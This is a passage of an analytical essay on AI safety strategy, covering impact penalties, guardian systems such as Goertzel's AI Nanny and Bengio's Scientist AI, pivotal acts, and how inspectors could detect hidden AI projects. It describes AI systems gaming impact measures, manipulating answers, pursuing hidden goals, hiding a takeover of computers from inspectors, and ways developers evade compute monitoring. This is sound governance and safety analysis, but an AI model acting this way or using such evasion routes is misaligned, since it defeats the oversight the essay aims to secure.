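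Safety research can also speed up dangerous capabilities. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not the AI goes out of control. If so, A's research could make B's system easier to control and still leave the world more dangerous.

Turner's method aims to prevent catastrophic side effects, not all harmful ones. The computer engineer Wei Dai points out that an AI that is safe only in this sense would not be safe for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget or making somebody more successful. People would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of catastrophe, where some lesser damage might be worth accepting. A's customers want new drugs, so the system most suitable for helping the world may be one that A can't safely sell them.

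### Whether useful help has a low footprint

By the original definition, help that prevents a catastrophe is not low-footprint. If A's AI writes the report that persuades B to stop, the world ends up as far from the baseline as if the AI had disabled B's computers. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to write a worse report. Yudkowsky's *low impact* article also warns that an AI that had to count the rescue of the world as impact might do its part in whatever way made success least likely, or act afterwards to restore the original level of danger.

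A can avoid this by exempting the AI's advice, but A can then claim only that the AI has a small footprint apart from whatever people do because of its advice, and that could be almost anything.

Without an exemption, the penalty allows help only if each piece has a small foreseeable effect. Suppose a safety report earns u = 0.9 and has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If R is 0.02 and μ is 10, the report scores 0.7 and the AI writes it. Fifty such reports with independent chances, each from an AI that considers only its own report, would together have a 64% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

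Armstrong and Levinstein list this kind of accumulation as a danger of their approach, since many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but say this only patches one problem and doesn't prove there are no others. The penalty would be the same for fifty reports that each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A's staff would have to tell the helpful reports from the harmful ones before anyone acted on them. Yudkowsky suggests that a good measure of impact might help here, even if nobody used it as a penalty, by identifying a plan's largest effects for people to approve or reject.

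## Guardian systems that would police other AI projects

If one developer's low-footprint AI won't stop rivals from building unrestrained systems, somebody else could build a guardian system, which is a capable AI or network of AIs that detects dangerous AI projects and stops them. Proposals range from an AI that runs much of the planet to one that only answers questions.

### The main proposals

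The best-known guardian is the AI Nanny. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a vast number of robots. It would block any technology that threatened its work, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted humanity to use that time to learn how to build a much more intelligent AI safely. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a nanny that would prevent such an AI from ever being built.

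Goertzel did not expect restraint by one country to work. He wrote in 2011 that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would most likely see a fantastic opportunity rather than an example to imitate.

Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period in which every new project carries a risk of catastrophe:

- International coordination.
- A sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligent AI that acts on its own across the world.
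- A project that uses powerful AI to gain the ability to stop others.
- Some other decisive technological advantage.

Dewey adds that any strategy has to still work if governments take over or restrict AI projects, and when many projects cannot or will not pay for safety.

Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions mainly by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with. Under "no AI", governments ban the technology or someone prevents its use. Under "one AI", the first superintelligent AI stops anyone from creating another. Under "net of AIs", many AIs watch each other and combine against any that tries to take over, as the immune system attacks a cancerous cell. In a final group of proposals, people become part of the AI systems.

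They also describe weaker versions of the nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network that has little intelligence and enforces a ban on self-improving AI. Another is a police force of narrow AIs, each of which can do only a few things.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has proposed two different guardians. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he calls for a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies that would build AI to defend people against rogue AIs. Governments would provide most of the money but not control the laboratories. The laboratories would share their results with each other but keep many of them from the public, so that attackers could not design around the defences. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AIs of comparable power.

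Bengio's later guardian would do much less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. The system would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

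Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. He said at Davos in 2025 that most leading companies had put their money into agents instead, according to Fortune (2026).

### Finding and judging dangerous projects

A guardian first has to detect B's project. That requires access to data centres, networks and company records in every country where somebody could build a dangerous AI, and the legal right to use that access. *First human upload as AI Nanny* goes further, arguing that the only way to prevent dangerous AI is to create an AI that can monitor and control all places in the world. Goertzel thought the surveillance technology would arrive anyway, for more ordinary reasons. A guardian with this access can still miss a hidden project or find it too late. Even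 if it succeeds, a government could use the same records to find its political opponents.

Once the guardian has found a project, it must decide whether the project is dangerous. If dangerous projects are rare, even a very accurate guardian can flag more harmless projects than dangerous ones. Suppose it examines 10,000 projects a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and correctly classifies 99% of each kind. It flags about 10 dangerous projects and 100 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven flagged projects are harmless. It has about a 90% chance of catching all 10 dangerous ones. To reduce false alarms to one a year, it would have to classify about 99.99% of harmless projects correctly.

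The guardian probably also has to be as capable as the systems it judges. Bengio said a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero therefore hopes to demonstrate its method on a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a system as large as the leading ones.

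*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves limits on what such filters can reliably block. It also asks why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the trusted one were equally capable. One answer is that customers want an AI that can take actions, and the Scientist AI only makes predictions.

LawZero's latest work deals with whether people could trust the guardian's judgments. An AI rewarded for the effects of its answers might learn to manipulate people. If asked whether B's project is dangerous, it could give whichever answer led to the result it preferred. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's team, proposes a training method that rewards only how well the AI's hypotheses explain the data, never the effects of its answers. The team calls this property consequence invariance. The AI also learns to distinguish "somebody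 claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

The mathematical argument is that serious harm would require many separate dishonest answers, all pushing in the same direction. If it took 20 such answers, and each had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. A hidden goal would make the errors correlated, so this calculation would no longer hold. The team argues that the training gives the AI no reason to develop such a goal and penalises the inaccuracy that pursuing one would require.

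The result rests on assumptions that nobody has tested at scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also states that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people, single honest mistakes, or larger systems that act on the AI's predictions. These exclusions matter a great deal for a guardian, because one honest mistake could be enough to let a dangerous project through, and a guardian that stops projects by itself is a larger system that acts on the AI's predictions.

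### Stopping them

A guardrail can block an action before it happens, but only if the developer has installed it. A might well install one, but B, who declined an impact penalty because it made the product less useful, has a similar reason to decline a guardrail. LawZero's guardrail therefore restrains only the systems of developers who choose to install it, until a law, or pressure from insurers and customers, makes every developer use it.

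A guardian needs some form of force, and the authority to use it, to stop a developer who refuses to comply. Turchin and colleagues compare such a guardian to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When that agency has failed, other countries have turned to sanctions, as they did against Iran and North Korea, or to military action. An agency for AI would need to act much faster, and Turchin and colleagues think it would amount to a world government whose only purpose was to contain AI. They see almost no support for creating one unless a spectacular accident happens first.

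An AI belonging to one country would have even less authority. If an American AI shut down a Chinese project, China could treat this as an act of war. Turchin and colleagues use Dewey's distinction between a proactive guardian, which prevents others from building powerful AI, and a reactive one, which lets them build it and steps in only to limit the danger. A reactive guardian provokes less resistance but has less time to respond, since it might face an AI that can kill everyone quickly with a single local act, such as releasing an engineered virus.

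Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a well-behaved AI could win such a contest. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that causing a catastrophe is often easier than preventing one. An out-of-control AI can steal, lie and hack. But even if a safe AI's technology is perfect, the people in charge of it have to obey the law and take time to check its proposals, and they would probably refuse the measures most likely to work because those would be illegal or look outrageous.

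The numbers also favour the attacker. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has only a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row.

Defenders also have some advantages. If well-behaved AIs come first and spend several years building up industry, computer security and protection against disease, a new rogue AI starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. A rogue AI may also attack too early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Weak early attacks would warn people and give the guardian practice. This helps only if those attacks fail and later systems don't learn from the failures.

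Byrnes's point about permission seems the hardest to answer, because better technology doesn't help with it. Governments could authorise emergency measures in advance, but they would have to agree on what counts as an emergency.

### Holding the guardian to account

Somebody must be able to inspect the guardian, overrule it and switch it off. They need enough technical skill to understand what it is doing and enough authority that its owner can't refuse. Accountability can fail because the owner uses the guardian for something other than policing other AI projects, or because nobody can correct it once it is running.

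Goertzel tried to build accountability into the nanny's goals. It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals. Goertzel admits that it could misread this last instruction too, and then misread the others without being open to correction. His list also requires the nanny to prevent the development of technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals, which conflicts with accountability because a working off-switch is such a technology.

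According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny AI would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. In a comment on *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post about Goertzel's article, Vladimir Nesov said a nanny AI seemed even harder, because its designers would face the usual difficulties and also have to specify one particular wish correctly.

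Goertzel found this wholly implausible. In his view, the worst problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself to become far more intelligent, and the nanny would not be allowed to do that. This restriction removes one serious difficulty, but the designers would still have to choose the right goals for a machine that controls much of the world, and an error they could correct in a smaller system might be permanent in this one.

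Even a guardian that worked perfectly would raise a problem of consent. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* compares imposing a good future on people to drugging a short-sighted stranger and correcting their eyesight while they are unconscious. The operation may go well, but the stranger has lost the right to choose. People argued publicly about similar questions in November 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and the heads of AI at OpenAI and Meta argued for keeping humans in charge.

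### The footprint problem

Developer A limits its AI's footprint because nobody can be sure that a powerful AI has the right goals. A guardian that could stop every careless developer would have to monitor nearly every data centre and be able to intervene there, so it would have one of the largest footprints of any machine. The world would then depend on the goals of its most powerful system, which is what the impact penalty was meant to avoid.

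It might still be a good trade. In the example with five developers who each carry a 10% risk, the total risk without a guardian is 41%. Suppose a guardian prevents some fraction of the catastrophes that each developer would otherwise cause, but has its own independent chance of causing one:

| Share of catastrophes prevented | Guardian's own risk 0% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.6% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 45.8% |
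| 90% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 14.4% | 33.4% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 30.3% |

A guardian that prevents 90% of catastrophes is better than no guardian even if its own risk is 30%. But in practice the two numbers are probably linked, because the access and power that help a guardian catch more also make it more dangerous. Beyond some point, strengthening the guardian makes the world less safe. For example, if raising its success rate from 90% to 99% also raises its own risk from 5% to 10%, the total risk rises slightly, from 9.7% to 10.4%.

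The table also includes only catastrophes. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists three dangers from advanced AI: weak groups that cause chaos, strong ones that concentrate power, and AI that escapes control. A guardian could reduce the risk of chaos and escape while giving its owner more power than anyone has had before.

One way to improve the trade-off is for the guardian to report what it finds and leave the action to people. LawZero's predictor is close to this, since it only gives probabilities, and separate code that people can audit does everything else. People could ignore the guardian if it went wrong, but they could also ignore correct warnings, and they may be too slow to stop a dangerous system that acts within hours. Over time, officials might approve whatever the guardian recommends, which would give it most of the power of one that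 acts on its own. It would also involve just as much surveillance.

Several states could run the guardian together and require a vote before it stops a project. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a government that would abuse the system. If three votes are enough, the chance that abusers get control is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single owner. If each state would vote to stop a dangerous project 80% of the time, the group would act against 94% of such projects. Requiring all five votes would make abuse almost impossible, but the group would then act against only 33% of dangerous projects. These figures depend on the votes being independent, which is optimistic for allies who share intelligence and fear the same rivals.

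Bengio's network divides power differently, by giving each laboratory its own AI. No vote is necessary, and no single laboratory can dominate. But each new laboratory is another place where someone could lose control of an AI. If each of five laboratories has a 2% chance of creating a rogue AI, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. The network is safer than a single laboratory only if the other four can usually defeat the rogue, so it depends on defence being easier than Byrnes thinks. The secrecy Bengio proposes also makes outside oversight harder, because the public cannot check secret methods.

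An expiry date limits how long people must trust the guardian. If the guardian has a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong each year, the total risk is 18% over Goertzel's 200 years but only 2% over 20. A short term is useful only if people learn to build safe AI within it, since the original danger returns when the guardian stops. Goertzel relies on the guardian's own goals to make it stop, which is no protection if those goals are what went wrong. It would be better for the guardian's access to lapse unless people renew it.

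Most people could use low-footprint AI while a separate guardian polices the remaining projects. Turchin and colleagues suggest selling cheap, safe "robotic brains" that cannot improve themselves but can do almost everything customers need. This would remove much of the economic reason to build anything else. A company like A could sell the ordinary systems, and a public body could run one guardian under much closer supervision than anyone could give to millions of products. The guardian would have fewer projects to find, though the remaining developers would be those who most wanted an unrestrained system. The cheap systems would also have to be nearly as good as B's, which an impact penalty makes difficult.

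This division of labour looks like the most promising of the four because it confines the large footprint to one system, without eliminating it.

### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

A developer could skip these arrangements and plan to use its own AI to shut down everyone else's. In such a pivotal act, the developer might threaten competitors until they stopped, hack into their computers, or send tiny robots to destroy their chips.

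Andrew Critch argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The developer has to hire people who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions become less willing to work with it. Inside the team, new recruits express doubts, colleagues wonder whether they will betray the plan, and people get on badly. If the team acquires a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it at once, before a competitor can stop them.

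People also change jobs, so rivals would eventually hear of the plan. They would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would hurry to finish first. Turchin and colleagues worry that a country that expects a rival's AI to attack as soon as it is ready might launch a nuclear strike to stop the project. They cite Herman Kahn's warning that merely building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. This fits the race model described earlier, in which the risk is higher when teams mind each other's success more. Gan's most favourable results for a leader who pauses depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, but they do not account for how the other country would react to knowing this.

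Critch accepts that AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone, and that some other project would probably do so if the world let them all continue. But he denies that the leading developer must therefore stop them itself. That developer could instead demonstrate surprising AI abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate AI. He supports developing weapons that destroy computer hardware without hurting people, for use against an AI that has escaped, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

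One reply is that Critch lists the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing the alternatives. A single team might be far more likely to succeed than a coalition of governments, even after rivals react. Governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although that danger is much easier to understand than the danger from AI and much less money is at stake.

How much rivals' reactions matter depends on a plan's chance of success. If a plan has a 5% chance of removing the whole 41% risk, rivals who hurry in response would cancel the benefit if they raised the risk in the other 95% of cases to just over 43%. If the chance of success is 20%, they would have to raise the risk in the remaining cases to about 51%. Critch's argument is therefore strongest against plans that would probably fail, which are also the plans that many developers could announce.

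Success might also be hard to sustain. If a team destroyed the world's AI chips, every government would treat it as an enemy and factories would start making replacements. The team would have to defeat armies or persuade governments to accept what it had done. An AI that could do either safely might be almost as hard to build as one that people could trust with everything.

Supporters answer that a pivotal act is meant to be a limited task, so that nobody has to give the AI open-ended control. A comment on *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* distinguishes taking control of the world forever from preventing any other AI from doing so for the foreseeable future, which people call by the same name. Preventing a takeover might be much easier than carrying one out. The team would still have to intervene in every other serious AI project in the world, so its footprint would be substantial,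 though smaller than a world government's.

### Whether governments could do the job instead

Some people think ordinary regulation could replace a guardian. One company's safe AI would not stop careless developers from building unsafe ones, so governments would have to restrict those developers anyway, and could use almost the same rules without waiting for a safe AI. Developers who proved their systems safe could carry on. Many industries already work under rules like this.

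Critics reply that a state able to prevent dangerous AI permanently would have to be more stable than any in history, and that its rulers could use the same powers to suppress dissent. If so, regulation by officials has the same accountability problem as a guardian AI. Goertzel adds that regulators are slow and that destructive technology keeps getting cheaper.

Regulation is a better choice than a guardian system as long as dangerous projects are large and few, and it needs no machine with unusual power. If building a dangerous system takes a huge data centre, inspectors have a few thousand sites to consider. Governments could also control chip factories, of which Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 worldwide in 2019. If a dangerous AI could run on ordinary home computers, enforcing the rules would require surveillance almost as thorough as the nanny's. States could also threaten to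 sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, but this works only if they can detect the project and are willing to risk a war.

### How much time a guardian buys

A guardian is usually meant to give people time to learn how to build a safe superintelligence. Shutting down every competing project removes the pressure from rivals, but people inside the successful coalition may still push for a quick decision. Patients want the cures a more powerful AI could provide, and leaders may fear losing office before they can choose what happens next.

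Suppose a guardian stops all other projects and the United Nations must decide what goals to give its successor. Every proposal is good except one, which scales each person's wishes so that they all vary by the same amount, then adds them up. This sounds fair, but a flaw in the method would produce an AI that gently persuades people to live shorter lives and have fewer children, and humanity would contentedly die out over a few dozen generations. Somebody will probably notice the flaw if the UN has a century to decide. But even though the guardian worked exactly as planned, the UN might choose that proposal if political pressure forces a decision within a year.

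Goertzel's guardian must hand over control within 200 years, but nothing in his design stops people from demanding the handover in the second year. Research on what goals a superintelligence should have is therefore worth doing before anyone builds a guardian.

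## Detecting rivals' unrestrained projects

A guardian, treaty partner or government that wants to stop B's project first has to find it. A large AI project needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them, as much electricity as a town and hundreds of skilled people. Outsiders can look for traces of all of these to judge how large a project is, but they can't tell from them whether it is restrained, because A's restrained project leaves the same traces.

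### What a large project gives away

Chips are a good place to start because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every new AI chip and track it to its buyer.

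Chips already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that smuggled chips have no formal records, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

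Anyone with satellite images can look for the building. The usual unit for comparing AI hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, often cooling towers, which are rare on a building that small. One image-sorting program found every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW) in its test sample and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten show how the signs fade as a project shrinks:

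| Size in H100s | Power | What an outside observer sees | Estimated data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

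Electricity companies can look for customers with high, steady demand, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. A project can also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

These limits apply to projects that make no effort to hide. If an owner tries to hide a project, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret data centre of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be hard to hide.

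B could rent chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. The cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, so a government could make it check customers' identities and report large jobs. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such identity checks. B might still divide its work among several providers, or rent from one in a country outside the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests making cloud companies responsible for reporting violations, so that failing to report one could count as evidence of complicity.

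A project's staff may be harder to hide than its chips. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built the data centres. Former colleagues may notice when well-known researchers disappear into an unfamiliar organisation, and any insider could become a whistleblower. If each of 287 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 94%. With 30 people, that chance falls to 26%, and it is lower if B picks them for their loyalty. Small teams become more practical as AI takes over more of the research.

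Once B sells its system, anyone can buy access and test it. But B may keep its most capable system for its own research, or recognise the testers and give them a safer version. Baker and colleagues warn that the economic or military effects of a secret system may not become visible until the system has done harm.

### Combining the signs

Baker and colleagues combine these outside signs with equipment inside data centres. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Developers declare their chips and what they use them for, and inspectors then check four things:

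- The declared work took place as described.
- It followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large data centre missing from the declarations.

There are six layers of checks, and each could in principle cover all four points:

| Layer | What it is meant to catch | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | False claims about the code and data behind a model, and undeclared work | Current features are probably hackable, and replacing 4 million chips could cost $120 billion |
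| Network taps that record data passing between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and full coverage could take millions of devices |
| Sensors such as power meters, with trusted computers that rerun samples of the declared work | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Inspectors could add them to existing chips, but technical problems remain and small violations could escape |
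| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an insider knows about | Could start soon, but depend on how many insiders there are and how loyal |
| Staff interviews | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | Could start soon, but depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence agencies | Any violation, including hidden data centres | Already at work, but other countries cannot easily check their findings |

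To find hidden data centres, the technical layers rely mainly on tracing chips from the factory onwards, or on chips and servers that do not run without permission.

Evading one layer can also expose a violator to another. A state that wanted to defeat the chips' security features would need engineers to do it, and one of them might talk. If three layers each independently missed 40% of violations, together they would miss only about 6%.

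But a violator can choose which of the four checks to evade. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of secret jobs in declared data centres but only 30% of secret data centres. B would then build a secret data centre and face a 30% chance of getting caught, however good the other checks were.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly judges that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One version of its plan would install verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests without exposing secrets. Countries acting alone can see only the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as how much it invests in chips and power.

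*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter scheme, in which the United States and China would lead a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

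The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think governments could watch for such research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, which seems to contradict Harack and colleagues. The apparent conflict arises partly because the treaty has a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and let the inspectors confirm they are off. Harack and colleagues want even secret military computing to continue under verified rules, which is a much harder problem.

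As Gan describes it, the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause by both countries has many of the same elements. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that proposed agreements to restrict dangerous AI projects concentrate on controlling chips that inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous projects get smaller. If inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for existing chips once, when the agreement begins, but any they miss in that search stay hidden.

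### Why counting chips does not reveal an impact penalty

Suppose inspectors have found both A's data centre and B's. Each has 20,000 chips and trains one model for 100 days. A trains a low-footprint system by maximising u − μR with μ set to 10. B trains an unrestrained one by maximising u alone, which is the same as setting μ to zero. The buildings, chips and electricity bills could be identical, because the two projects need differ only in one number in the training code.

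Measuring power use more closely doesn't solve this. Patterns in a data centre's power use may show whether it is training a model or running one, but Baker and colleagues consider these patterns too coarse to check compliance with a rule about a particular kind of training.

A's project could even look worse than B's because, as Turner noted, an impact measure takes extra computation. If B's run takes 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the penalty adds 20%, A's takes 1.08 × 10²⁴, and only A would break the treaty's limit. A limit on size alone can therefore give developers another reason to leave the penalty out.

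Scher and colleagues can rely on chip counts because their treaty stops both low-footprint and unrestrained projects. An agreement that allowed large low-footprint systems but banned unrestrained ones would need evidence about how the systems were trained.

Whistleblowers could supply some of the evidence, since an engineer at a rival developer may know that the system's objective contains no penalty on its impact. But far fewer people know this than know that the project exists. If ten people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that inspectors find out is about 10%. The engineer also has a violation to report only if a rule requires the penalty.

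If B let inspectors test its code and training records, the technical layers could help them check the design of a known system, but not find a hidden project. Finding the project still matters, because inspectors can then ask B for proof. In nuclear inspections, a country's refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating AI developers the same way.

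### How cheaper training erodes detection

All these schemes work best when a dangerous system takes a large data centre to build. Each year, better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely:

- Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of 3 times.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times.
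- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times, and possibly ten or more.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds anything from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, by a method its authors call quite unreliable.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at about 60 times, by looking at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training.

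MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff also wrote the treaty proposal and *The Closing Window*.

A small hidden project may not benefit from algorithmic progress at the full rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits depend on the scale of training. If the gains appear mainly in very large training runs, the figures above overstate how quickly a small cluster becomes dangerous.

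To see what these rates mean for a fixed limit, consider a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The largest training runs have probably exceeded that already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a 100-day run needs about 29,000 chips. A data centre of that size draws roughly 30 MW, and satellites can find it. If the requirement falls by a factor r every year, the number of chips needed after t years is 29,000/rᵗ:

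| | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed after one year | 9,600 | 2,900 | 480 |
| Chips needed after two years | 3,200 | 290 | 8 |
| Time until 10,000 chips are enough and satellites become unreliable | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Time until the run falls below the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ban | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| Time until 16 unmonitored chips are enough | 6.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |

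The ban fully covers this ability on the first day. After 4.2 years at the slowest of these rates, a developer can train an AI with the same ability without breaking the ban. A developer who trains for a year instead of 100 days needs only about a quarter as many chips, so they can avoid detection by satellite sooner.

The choice of limit matters too. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁷ would not cover this example even at the start.

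Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would have to watch many more data centres. Roughly a thousand are above 10 MW, and perhaps thirty thousand are above 0.1 MW. The five years that Harack and colleagues want for preparation also look long. At the slowest rate in the table, the project shrinks from 29,000 chips to about 120 in that time. Harack and colleagues assume rapid progress and design their scheme to work for small data centres, but inspectors would still need to know where to find them.

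A growing supply of chips makes the problem worse. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months. If B keeps hiding the same share of its computing power, it has four times as much hidden after a year. If training is also three times as efficient by then, B can do twelve times as much in secret.

B could also spread one training run over many small sites. When the dangerous run needs 290 chips, B could use 19 clusters of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy traffic between them, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Whistleblowers would be more useful here, because more sites probably mean more people who know.

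Scher and colleagues would slow the whole process by restricting research. Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme can permanently prevent a given ability from spreading. They see monitoring as a way to watch the most advanced projects, so that people learn about new dangers and can prepare defences before everyone has the same ability. This aim is more modest and fits the numbers better. Monitoring would give people time to prepare for B's system, but it would not stop later developers from building similar ones.

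### Released models

B may not need to train a large model if A has released the weights of one. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

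Suppose A publishes the weights of its low-footprint system. If the penalty is part of the software that chooses the system's actions, B can delete it without any training. If A trained the restraint into the weights, B has to train the model further. Training is usually estimated to take six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 GPUs could do that in under three hours.

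Whether so little training would be enough depends on how A built the restraint in. But B could do a hundred times as much on the same 16 chips in 11 days and still stay below the 10²² FLOP at which the treaty's monitoring begins.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it into one that is. By that definition, A's model may be dangerous even if its impact penalty works perfectly.

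Deleting a dangerous model may not help much either. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and according to Barnett, proving to other countries that no copy survives is an unsolved problem. If copies might survive, governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, even on clusters of a few chips. Baker and colleagues think security features in the chips, or network taps, might confirm that a model's weights remain encrypted and that inspectors know about all its uses. These checks would work only for copies that had never reached an unmonitored machine. Developer A can avoid part of this danger by publishing its penalty's design but keeping its model's weights private.

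## Proving to outsiders that a system is low-footprint

Suppose inspectors have found A's data centre, and A tells them that the system inside has an impact penalty. B wants evidence of this before it holds back too. Watching what A's system does to the world is a poor way to verify low impact, though it is the natural approach.

### Why clean records prove little

An AI that succeeds on Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability measure leaves an inspector very little to find, but so can a system that changes a great deal and hides it. The ideal reasoner in that measure can sample everything, down to stray atoms, while a real inspector has only server logs, bank transfers and news reports. An AI could take over a thousand computers and hide this from the inspector by altering a few files.

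Suppose an inspector thinks at first that A's system is equally likely to be low-footprint or to be unrestrained and good at hiding. Suppose also that a low-footprint system always leaves clean records, and that an unrestrained one that is good at hiding leaves them 90% of the time. Finding clean records then raises the probability that the system is low-footprint from 50% to only 53%.

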